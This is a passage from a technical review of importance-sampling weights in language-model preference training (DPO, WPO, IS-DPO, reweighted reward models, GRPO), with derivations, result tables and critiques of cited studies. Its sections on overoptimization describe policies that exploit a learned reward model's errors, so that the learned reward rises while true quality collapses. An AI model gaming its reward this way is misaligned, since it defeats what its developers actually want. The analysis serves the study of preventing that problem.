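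The omission matters even when the current policy generated the data. Such data need no correction, but weighting by the policy's own probability still favours its most likely responses. If three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unnormalized weight changes their shares to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Length normalization and alignment greatly reduce this distortion.

Ackermann and colleagues used DPO and WPO as baselines for their own method, which applies the ratio to the reward model. The table gives win rates against reference responses. A larger reward model judged these comparisons and also labelled the training pairs.

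| Task | Model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 43.7% ± 0.7 | 47.0% ± 2.2 |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| Summarization | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% |

WPO did better than DPO in three settings and worse in three, with an average gain of 0.1 percentage points, although it is described as a consistent improvement. Only the first row of results has more than one seed.

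These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because the experiments test different things. Ackermann and colleagues sampled all their pairs from the initial model, so a mismatch arose only as training changed the model. They also used the length-normalized weight without either alignment, the variant that gained least on UltraFeedback. The findings on stability do conflict. Ackermann and colleagues found that WPO and DPO both got worse with longer training, so they stopped both summarization runs after 100,000 of about 278,000 pairs.

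### IS-DPO and the KL penalty

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) weight each pair by the full ratio w(y⁺) · w(y⁻), with the reference policy in the denominator. They call the general approach IS-DAAs, for direct alignment algorithms with importance sampling, and its DPO version IS-DPO. The approach targets overoptimization, in which the policy drifts far from the reference while its quality falls. They argue that offline DPO's substitute for the KL penalty stops working once the policy has moved away from the reference.

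That substitute appears when one expands the DPO loss around a margin of zero:

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

The linear term widens the margin, and the squared term limits how much it widens. IPO needs no approximation because its loss is already quadratic.

Write ℓ(y) for log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so that the margin of y₁ over y₂ is ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂). The gradient of h²/2 is then

[ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)] · [∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)].

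Suppose both responses are independent samples from the current policy. Multiplying out the gradient of the squared term gives some products that involve one response and some that mix the two. The mixed products average to zero because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The single-response products average to twice the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the squared term acts as a KL penalty when the pairs are on-policy.

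If the responses come from the reference policy instead, the mixed products no longer average zero. They add

2 · KL(π_ref ‖ π) · (average of ∇ log π over the reference's responses).

Gradient descent subtracts this term, which lowers the probability of responses typical of the data. This effect grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The lost probability must go to unlabeled responses outside the data. Multiplying each pair by the ratio converts the average over the reference's pairs back into one over the policy's pairs, which restores the KL gradient.

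Nguyen and colleagues check this on a problem with four actions, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 under the reference policy and rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. They fit a policy to the KL-regularized optimum at values of β from 0.05 to 1, then measure the cosine similarity between the gradients of the squared term and the true KL penalty. The similarity stays high throughout with the ratio, but without it the similarity falls quickly at small β and can turn negative.

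The effect is easy to calculate for a policy with one free score per action. At the optimum for β = 1, the unweighted similarity is 0.91. At the optimum for β = 0.05, where the policy chooses the second action 99.98% of the time, the similarity is −0.05. Weighting by the exact ratio makes it 1 in both cases. This calculation uses exact averages, so it shows the bias but leaves out the variance. At β = 0.05, the effective share of reference pairs is only 1%, even with four actions.

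For language models, IS-DPO therefore caps the weight at a constant ε. The paper's formula takes the maximum of the ratio and ε, which would set a floor, but the text describes a cap, so the formula should take the minimum.

### IS-DPO's results

In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for two epochs to summarize Reddit posts. A separate reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the training and then got worse. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level, at a much lower KL divergence from the reference. They report that IS-DPO had the highest average win rate at each of three values of β, with three seeds per method.

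They also varied the cap. The best setting, log ε = 1, limits a pair's weight to about 2.7. It gave a win rate of about 92% and the largest KL divergence of the settings tested. This cap is very low, since raw ratios for long text can reach the millions. With it, IS-DPO can reduce a pair's influence almost to zero but can raise it only a little.

The gains on dialogue were smaller. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, IS-DPO raised the win rate over the dataset's chosen responses from 71.1% to 74.0% with a GPT-4-class judge, and from 81.8% to 84.6% with a reward model. The first comparison used 256 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 2.8 points. Models trained on UltraFeedback had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 5.8% with DPO, 6.3% with IS-DPO, and 6.9% with χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

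### Correction or early stopping

The weight in IS-DPO may help because it nearly stops training on pairs whose responses have both become much less likely, which has little to do with imitating on-policy data. The weight's logarithm is the sum ℓ(y⁺) + ℓ(y⁻), whereas the margin is the difference ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻). DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. Suppose training has reduced the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 30. The margin is 20, and with β = 0.01 the factor inside the DPO gradient is still 0.45, so DPO continues to widen the margin. IS-DPO gives the pair a weight of e^(−40), so in effect it has stopped training on that pair.

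Nguyen and colleagues give a similar account. They observed that the average ratio fell during training and that updates came from progressively fewer examples, which they compare to early stopping. At low β, the square root of the KL divergence levelled off at about 5.5, without an evaluation set being used to decide when to stop. They say the resulting bias may be "a blessing in disguise", because the policy stops changing where the data can no longer guide it.

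This is hard to reconcile with a faithful correction. Exact ratios average 1 over fresh samples from the behaviour policy, however far the current policy has moved. If the average drops on the training data, then the data lack the responses that the current policy has come to favour, the cap has removed the weight of the few that are there, or the denominator is wrong. In the previous section's normal model of log ratios, a cap of 2.7 lowers the average weight to 0.49 when the log ratio for a pair has a variance of 4, and to 0.04 when the variance is 20.

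AdamW, the version of Adam used in these experiments, partly offsets such a decline. But at its usual setting, it averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, so the updates still shrink if the weights fall faster than this average adjusts.

Early stopping does not fully explain IS-DPO's results, because at β = 0.1 it moved further from the reference than the other methods and also achieved a higher win rate. Shuffling the weights among the pairs, or training DPO with a step size that follows IS-DPO's average weight, would help to separate the effect of early stopping from the effect of weighting particular pairs, but Nguyen and colleagues report neither control.

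### When the reference did not write the data

The derivation of IS-DPO assumes that the reference policy generated the pairs. That cannot be true of the dialogue experiments, because both datasets are older than Llama 3.2. The paper does not state which model wrote the responses in the summarization data.

With the wrong denominator, the weighted average no longer describes the current policy's pairs. This is clearest at the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the reference. Every ratio is then 1, so IS-DPO is identical to DPO, no matter how much the data differ from what the policy would generate. In the example of formal and informal responses, 81% of the weighted pairs would still be formal. IS-DPO can adjust only for the policy's drift during training. Nguyen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses from Anthropic's dataset, which brings the reference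 closer to the behaviour policy but does not make them equal.

WPO responds to a mismatch present from the start, since it gives low weight to text that is unlikely under the initial policy. The choice between the methods therefore depends partly on how the data was generated. If the developer sampled the pairs from the reference model and recorded their probabilities, IS-DPO has the right ratio and WPO does not. If the pairs come from a public dataset generated by unknown models, neither weight is a true correction, and the developer can only test whether either one helps.

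*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) applies importance sampling to the two possible verdicts on a pair, treating each as having a behaviour probability of 1/2. The ratio corrects for how often each verdict appears but not for which responses are in the dataset, so it does not address this mismatch. Without a reference model, the method matched DPO's average accuracy of 62.0% on a set of standard benchmarks, while IPO averaged 59.1%.

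### WPO in text-to-speech

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, published in October 2026, tests WPO in a setting with a clear mismatch. Each pair combines a chosen recording from outside the model with a rejected one that the initial model generated. The outside speech comes from either human readers or Qwen3-TTS, a stronger speech generator. The table covers runs with β = 0.1 that trained directly on the outside speech. It gives the percentage of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, so lower is better.

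| Model in training | Source of chosen speech | LibriTTS: DPO | LibriTTS: WPO | SEED: DPO | SEED: WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Human readers | 4.59 | 4.81 | 6.33 | 6.58 |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.27 | 3.22 | 2.60 | 3.29 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Human readers | 18.12 | 13.03 | 5.25 | 4.58 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 7.54 | 7.59 | 4.46 | 4.77 |

WPO did better in three of the eight comparisons. It did better in four of eight under a second training scheme, which began with recordings that were part expert and part model. Most of these results are single estimates, and many of the differences are small. The clearest gain cut GPT-SoVITS's error rate from 18.12% to 13.03%, which was still higher than the 9.50% before training.

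The design of the pairs may explain the lack of a consistent gain. All the rejected recordings come from the initial model, so early in training their weights should be similar, and most of the variation in WPO's weight comes from the chosen responses. Weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than DPO in most of Zhou and colleagues' settings.

Lowering β to 0.01 made both DPO and WPO collapse. With human readers as the source, CosyVoice's error rate on LibriTTS rose from 3.9% before training to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO. The average log-probability per token of the initial model's own speech fell by 22.3 under DPO and by 8.4 under WPO. The fall was probably smaller under WPO because its weight shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely, much as IS-DPO's does. At the same β, error rates were 3.8% with APO-zero and 3.7% with NCA, two losses that act on the chosen and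 rejected responses separately instead of only on the margin. In this setting, the choice of loss therefore mattered far more than the weights.

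## Weighting the pairs that train a reward model

IS-DPO weights each pair by its importance ratio in the loss that trains the policy. The same ratio can weight pairs in the loss that trains a reward model, where it affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. This weighting can help only if it makes those scores more accurate for responses the current policy generates.

Ackermann and colleagues propose this as a remedy for overoptimization of the learned reward, which they explain as covariate shift under misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule that labels them stays the same. Here, the policy's responses change during training while the judge's preferences stay fixed. A misspecified reward model cannot match the judge everywhere, so its training favours accuracy on the responses most common in the data, which came from the first policy.

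### Overoptimization with unlimited data

Suppose each response has one of three levels of detail, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, so the middle level is best. The first policy produces the levels with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model has a single parameter, the score it adds per level, so its scores can rise or fall with detail but cannot peak at the middle level.

In pairs from the first policy, comparisons of levels 1 and 2 are six times as common as those of levels 2 and 3. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, the fitted score therefore rises by 0.31 per level. The table shows the best policy for this learned reward as the KL penalty β weakens.

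| β | Probabilities of levels 1, 2 and 3 | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.18 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.09 | 0.00, 0.08, 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks and then collapses. More pairs from the first policy would not help, since the fit is already exact for that policy.

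The policy in the third row has importance ratios of 1/6, 1 and 6 for the three levels. Multiplying the two ratios in each pair gives comparisons of levels 1 and 2 a weight of 1/6 and comparisons of levels 2 and 3 a weight of 6. Refitting with these weights changes the score to −0.31 per level, which correctly favours less detail for this policy.

The refitted model is still wrong about the first policy's responses. If the policy trains to the optimum again, with the same β but with KL measured from the current policy, it returns to its starting point. If the reward model were refitted after every small step, the policy would instead settle at the probabilities in the second row, where the fitted score is zero and the true reward is highest.

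### The retraining loop

Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modeling. It starts with ordinary RLHF, which fits a reward model to equally weighted pairs from the first policy and then uses PPO to train the policy against that model.

After a fixed amount of training (100,000 sampled responses in the main experiments), the developer computes each original pair's importance ratio between the current policy and the first policy. The developer then fits a new reward model to the same pairs and labels, weighting each pair by its ratio, and continues PPO with the new reward model.

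At the same time, the developer changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the first one, reasoning that the new reward model is most accurate near the current policy. The developer also resets the optimizer and PPO's value function, the model that predicts rewards, because both reflect the old reward model. A two-round run thus has one reweighted reward model and one change of KL reference, and a three-round run has two of each.

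The loop needs no new responses or labels for the reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds took 653 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary PPO.

### The error bound and the shift terms

Let W be the largest weight, C the largest possible loss on a pair and n the number of pairs. Ackermann and colleagues compare the weighted fit with the best reward model in the class, measuring both by their expected loss on the current policy's pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit is worse by at most

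4W · Rₙ + W · C · √((2/n) · ln(2/δ)).

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the model class can match random signs on n pairs. It is larger for more flexible classes and shrinks as n grows, so with enough data the weighted fit converges to the best reward model for the current policy.

But W multiplies both terms. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, keeping the same bound takes W² times as many pairs. In the example, W is 36, the weight of a pair with both responses at level 3, so the bound requires 1,296 times as many pairs. That is pessimistic, because the factor estimated from the effective sample size is about 15. For long text, W can be so large that the bound has no practical use.

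The unweighted fit has a different problem. With unlimited data, its excess loss on the current policy's pairs is at most the sum of two shift terms:

- the unweighted model's loss on the current policy's pairs, minus its loss on the first policy's pairs
- the loss on the first policy's pairs of the model that is best for the current policy, minus that model's loss on the current policy's pairs.

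Collecting more pairs from the first policy doesn't remove these terms. In the example, each is 0.044, and the actual excess loss is also 0.044.

The paper says both terms are positive whenever the two policies differ, but the definitions guarantee only that their sum is not negative. One term can be negative if, for instance, one policy's pairs are easier to predict. The sum is zero if a single reward model is best for both policies, as in the realizable case. A lasting error therefore requires both misspecification and distribution shift.

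### Results with a gold reward model

Human judges are too expensive for repeated tests, so Ackermann and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1. They used it to label the training pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and later to evaluate the trained policies. The dataset for summarizing Reddit posts had 278,496 pairs. The chat task used the AlpacaFarm dataset, limited to responses of at most 106 tokens.

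The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset.

| Task | Model | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 17.8% ± 4.5 | 62.9% ± 2.7 | 71.4% ± 2.9 | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
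| Summarization | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, each with its own initial policy and dataset. The other rows have one seed each. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, which replaces PPO's value function with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. In summarization, PPO and the three-round method both trained on 300,000 samples, so longer policy training does not explain the difference.

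The gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably overstated. Its PPO run did worse than the PPO runs of the smaller Pythia model and worse than DPO on the same model (64.8%). Poor tuning is a likely reason.

To check that the gains did not depend on the gold model, the researchers repeated the summarization test for Pythia 1B with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge. The win rate was 57.0% with PPO, 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. The researchers presented each pair of responses to the judge in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

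They also tried an alternative that retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses with synthetic labels. It samples ten responses to a prompt, groups them by meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. On summarization, this did worse than PPO, with 57.1% for Pythia 1B and 72.8% for Qwen.

### How much the weights varied

The language-model experiments hardly used the importance ratios, because Ackermann and colleagues flattened them with a relative ratio and a power of 0.001. If r is the full ratio for a pair, its weight was

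[r / (0.9 + 0.1r)]^0.001.

The expression in brackets is at most 10, so the weight is at most 1.0023. Weights can fall further below 1, but a log ratio of −100 still gives a weight of 0.90.

Suppose the current policy has a KL divergence of 25 from the first policy. In the normal model of log ratios from the section on importance weights, the log ratio for a pair has a variance of 100. The effective share of the data would be e^(−100) with the full ratio, but is 99.99% when the ratio is raised to the power 0.001. The small power removes nearly all of the variance in the weights, but also nearly all of the correction. The error bound for full ratios does not show that a reward model trained with these reduced weights converges to the best one for the current policy.

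The researchers suggest that a power of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the token ratios in the chat experiments. For 106 tokens, though, the geometric mean corresponds to a power of about 0.01.

They also varied the power, using the two-round method on a version of Pythia 1B trained on deduplicated text. Without the relative ratio, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all above PPO's 64.4%. The thirtyfold increase in the power brought no clear improvement. Even at 0.03, the effective share in the normal model is 91%, so none of these runs used strong weighting.

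The clearest support for the mechanism comes from a small experiment that did use the full ratios. A policy chose points on a plane, and a reward model with only four hidden units was trained to fit a bumpy reward function. Standard PPO stopped improving as the reward model became inaccurate, while the corrected version came close to the best policy after three rounds.

### Separating the weights from the KL reference

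If the weights barely changed in the language-model experiments, most of the gain must come from another part of the loop. A single-seed ablation on Pythia 1B suggests that part is the KL reference.

| Method | Reward model | KL reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | First policy | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function and optimizer reset | Original | First policy | 60.0% |
| PPO with moved KL reference | Original | Moved | 67.5% |
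| Full method, two rounds | Reweighted once | Moved once | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | Reweighted twice | Moved twice | 71.7% |

The paper does not state how many times the KL reference moved in the third row. If it moved once, the row should be compared with the two-round method. Moving the reference then accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained, and the remaining 1.1 could easily be noise. If it moved twice, the row should be compared with the three-round method, which leaves a more substantial 4.2 points, though still from a single run.

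Ackermann and colleagues emphasize that neither partial version matches the full method. They also tried a weaker KL penalty in ordinary PPO, which improved the gold score but did not match the full method. This is evidence that a weaker penalty does not fully explain the full method's improvement, but it does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the moved reference.

Even a remaining gap of 4.2 points would not prove that the weights helped, because the full method also trains a new reward model each round. A second model fitted to the same pairs can make somewhat different errors, so the policy may no longer benefit from exploiting the first model's mistakes. The comparison lacks a control run that retrains the reward model with equal weights and moves the KL reference the same number of times.

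In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) later studied moving the reference on its own, which they call reference resets. They kept the original, unweighted reward model and trained with GRPO, using the same summarization task and gold model. The last column repeats the earlier three-round results.

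| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets | PPO, reweighting and moved reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 89.6% |

For both Pythia models, resetting the reference without reweighting did at least as well as the full method. But resets did not help the larger Qwen model, whereas the full method had beaten PPO by 9.1 points there. The results in the last column come from a different algorithm and different tuning, so they don't show how much the weights contributed. On the AlpacaFarm chat task, resets did not consistently beat a fixed reference.

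Both papers also report better results from moving the reference less often. In the first, retraining every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining more often, although in theory the reward model should be retrained after every update. The researchers suggested this was because PPO's value function is inaccurate just after each reset. But the second paper had the same result using GRPO, which has no value function, and a reward model that never changed.

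### Why moving the reference can help

As with the two runs of Pre-DPO, repeated resets weaken the KL penalty. With the same reward model throughout, five rounds with penalty β have the same final optimum as one round with β/5. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared two such runs and found similar learned rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Gradually lowering β also helped, but less than resets did.

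They propose that long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions of the learned reward, where small changes to the policy have little effect on its score. The reward model's loss on the current policy's responses did fall late in each interval. The reward model stayed the same during the interval, so it became more accurate because the policy's responses changed. Their proof assumes continuous actions, so the support for language models comes from the experiments.

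Resetting the reference can also help when the reward is exact. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem with one prompt and an initial policy that gives the best responses a probability of at least 1/6. Policy-gradient training with a fixed reference can make those responses exponentially unlikely while the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, which prevents the collapse, while repeated rounds let the policy move far from where it started. A gain from moving the reference therefore does not by itself show that the reward model has improved.

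### When to weight the reward model's pairs

The case for weighting is strongest when the reward model is too limited to fit every response and the policy has moved only moderately. In the normal model, weighting the 278,496 summarization pairs by their full ratios makes them count as about 5,100 pairs when the KL divergence between the policies is 1, and as about 13 when it is 2.5. At a divergence of 25, keeping the effective sample size at half the number of pairs requires raising the ratios to a power of about 0.08, and the reward model is then fitted to a policy close to the first one.

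If the reward model can represent the true rewards, the only effect of unequal weights in large samples is to add variance. If the model in the detail example had a separate score for each level, the weights for the policy in the third row would quadruple the variance of the estimated difference between levels 1 and 2, and more than double the variance of the estimated difference between levels 2 and 3.

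Overoptimization can still occur in that case if the data are too sparse. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes it to distribution shift and uncertainty about responses that the data cover poorly. Importance weights increase this uncertainty because they base the fit on the few pairs that resemble the current policy's responses. Before weighting, a developer could label a small test set of the current policy's responses and track the reward model's errors on it as the original dataset grows. The cause is probably misspecification if the errors persist and a lack of data if they shrink.

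Computing the weights also requires the probability that the behaviour policy gave each response. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) allows for data from a mixture of policies, and for prompts distributed differently from those used in evaluation. The denominator of each response's ratio is then the response's probability under the mixture. The prompt probabilities no longer cancel, so each pair's weight also needs a prompt ratio.

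Other recent methods update the reward model without importance weights. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that change as the policy trains, so the reward scores can adapt in every round. In iterative RLHF, the developer retrains the reward model on new labelled responses from the current policy, which removes the need for a ratio. But *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that this creates a feedback loop, because the policy's responses determine the data for the next reward model, which then trains the policy.

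## Weights on freshly sampled responses and prompts in reinforcement learning

When a response comes straight from the current policy, its importance ratio is 1, so it needs no correction. Any other weight on it is a choice about what the policy should learn. Developers sometimes make this choice unintentionally. Common implementations weight responses by dividing each response's loss by its length, and GRPO weights prompts by dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards.

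### The reward that a response weight creates

Suppose a weight w multiplies each response's term in the policy gradient, and the developer treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. With a baseline b, the update is the average of

w(x, y) · (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x).

If w and b stay fixed during training, this is an ordinary policy gradient that maximizes the average of an effective reward, w · (r − b), instead of the average of r.

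The baseline b cancels in the unweighted policy gradient. With per-example weights, it contributes −b times the gradient of the average weight, as *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) shows. This term is generally not zero, because the policy can change the average weight by moving probability between heavily and lightly weighted responses.

Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0. The usual baseline is their average reward, about 0.633. Now suppose the first response has a weight of 3 and the others each have a weight of 1.

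| Fixed baseline | Effective rewards | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70, 1.00, 0.00 | 1 |
| 0.633 | 0.80, 0.37, −0.63 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.15, 0.15, −0.85 | 1 and 2 tie |
| 0.95 | −0.15, 0.05, −0.95 | 2 |

With the baseline fixed at 0.633, the optimal policy always gives response 1, although response 2 earns more.

### Baselines that follow the policy

Most algorithms recompute the baseline as the policy changes. If the baseline is the current policy's average reward for the prompt, it would be about 0.9 once the policy produced almost only response 1. Response 1 would then have an advantage near zero and response 2 an advantage of about 0.1, so the probability of response 2 would grow. Without a KL penalty, training therefore ends with the policy producing response 2, as it would without the weight.

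The same is true of any positive weights if the policy is tabular, meaning it can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. Such a policy stops changing only when w(r − J) equals the same number c for every response it still produces. Dividing by w gives r − J = c/w. The left side averages zero over the policy's responses, so c must be zero, and all the responses it still produces earn the same reward. If a better response exists, it has a positive advantage and gains probability even if it starts with very little.

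The weight still affects how the policy changes during training. Under natural-gradient training from equal probabilities, the probability of response 1 relative to response 2 rises until the average reward J reaches 0.85, when response 1 is about 1.3 times as likely, and then falls. Schwab proves that a small natural-gradient step never lowers the average reward of a tabular policy if the baseline is the current average reward, because the average reward changes at a rate equal to the average of w(r − J)².

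An ordinary gradient step has no such guarantee. In one of Schwab's examples, a policy fails after 100 steps 10% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time, and succeeds after 100 steps 80% of the time. Dividing by length gives the quick success 100 times the weight of the other outcomes. The average update makes the quick success so much more likely, at the expense of the slow one, that failure also becomes slightly more likely. In a simulation of a longer task, reward fell at first under this weighting, then recovered and exceeded the reward from training without it.

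Many algorithms use the mean reward of a group of G responses as the baseline, including the response being weighted. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, compared with leaving that response out, and the same factor appears when the responses have weights. If the baseline is the weighted average reward, the update optimizes that weighted average instead of the ordinary one.

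### Where the KL penalty goes

With a KL penalty, a tabular policy usually keeps several responses with different rewards. The residual test then depends on whether the weight multiplies the penalty too. The gradient of the KL-regularized objective, which *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives for sequences of actions, is the average of A_β · ∇ log π, where

A_β(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − b.

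The baseline b is now the current average of the reward minus the penalty. At the optimum π_opt, the reward minus the penalty equals β log Z(x) for every response, as shown in the derivation of DPO. Its average is also β log Z(x), so A_β is zero for every response and stays zero when multiplied by any positive weights. The argument with c/w also works with A_β in place of r − J, so π_opt is the weighted update's only stopping point among policies that give every response some probability.

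Many implementations of GRPO instead add the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. A response weight then multiplies r − J but not the penalty. Using the exact KL gradient, a tabular policy stops when w(r − J) − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response, which means

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp[w(x, y) · (r(x, y) − J)/β].

At the original optimum, the reward and penalty terms cancel, but neither is zero by itself, so scaling only one of them means they no longer cancel. The table gives the probabilities of the three responses, with a uniform reference policy and a weight of 3 on response 1.

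| β | No weight, or weight on all of A_β | Weight on r − J only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.44, 0.16 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.00 |

When the penalty is strong, J is below 0.9, so response 1 has a positive advantage and the weight makes it the most likely response. When the penalty is weak, J is above 0.9, so response 1 has a negative advantage and the same weight reduces its probability to nearly zero.

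GRPO usually estimates the penalty with a formula called K3. K3 averages to the right KL divergence, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that differentiating it directly gives the wrong gradient. If the whole response counts as one action, the result is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). In the example with β = 1, this changes the unweighted end point to 0.38, 0.43 and 0.19. Adding the weight then moves it to 0.45, 0.38 and 0.18, which again puts response 1 first.

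Shah and colleagues tested several placements of the penalty in on-policy training on mathematics problems, with rewards from a program that checks the answer. Of these, only subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave an unbiased gradient. Training with this placement was stable and produced better models than the biased alternatives, including on subjects outside the training data. They did not vary per-example weights, but this is also the placement that lets a developer weight the whole of A_β.

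### Prompt weights and shared parameters

A prompt weight multiplies every response to a prompt equally, so the baseline still cancels. The weight also does not change a tabular policy's optimum if it multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty. If it multiplies only the reward, a weight of 3 gives the same optimum as dividing β by 3 for that prompt.

Real policies share parameters across prompts, so improving success on one prompt can reduce it on another. Suppose a small increase in one parameter raises success on an easy prompt by 1 point and lowers success on an equally common hard prompt by 0.5 points. With equal weights, training raises the parameter. If the hard prompt has more than twice the easy prompt's weight, training lowers the parameter, and average success falls.

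Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, analyse this effect for training that maximizes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This objective multiplies each prompt's single-attempt gradient by a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the prompt's success rate. If the success rates in the example are 80% and 10%, the weights for k = 4 are 0.03 and 2.9, so the parameter moves in the direction that lowers single-attempt success. More generally, they show that single-attempt success falls when prompts whose gradients oppose the average gradient get enough weight.

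### The prompt weight inside GRPO

Within each prompt's group of responses, GRPO computes an advantage as

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards weights every response in the group by 1 over that standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards in a large group, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It equals 2 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a "question-level difficulty bias" because very easy and very hard questions get more weight than under the average-reward objective.

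Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO with such rewards maximizes an increasing function of each prompt's success rate p. For large groups, this function is 2 arcsin √p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that solving every prompt maximizes both this objective and the ordinary objective. Until every prompt is solved, the two objectives differ in how they trade success on one prompt against success on another.

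Hard prompts still contribute less to a GRPO update than medium ones. The update for a prompt is proportional to the average gradient of its correct responses minus that of its incorrect ones. The last three columns give the multiplier on that difference.

| Success rate | GRPO's prompt weight | No division | GRPO | Prompt weight of 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.59 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
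| 0.25 | 2.31 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 2.31 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 4.59 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

In small groups the weight varies much less. With eight responses, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50 whenever the group has both correct and incorrect answers, so the weight is between 2 and 3. When all eight responses fail, which happens 66% of the time at a success rate of 0.05, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the reward term. The remaining groups have a higher success rate than the prompt's true rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) explains that correct answers to hard prompts in these groups therefore get too small an advantage on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this.

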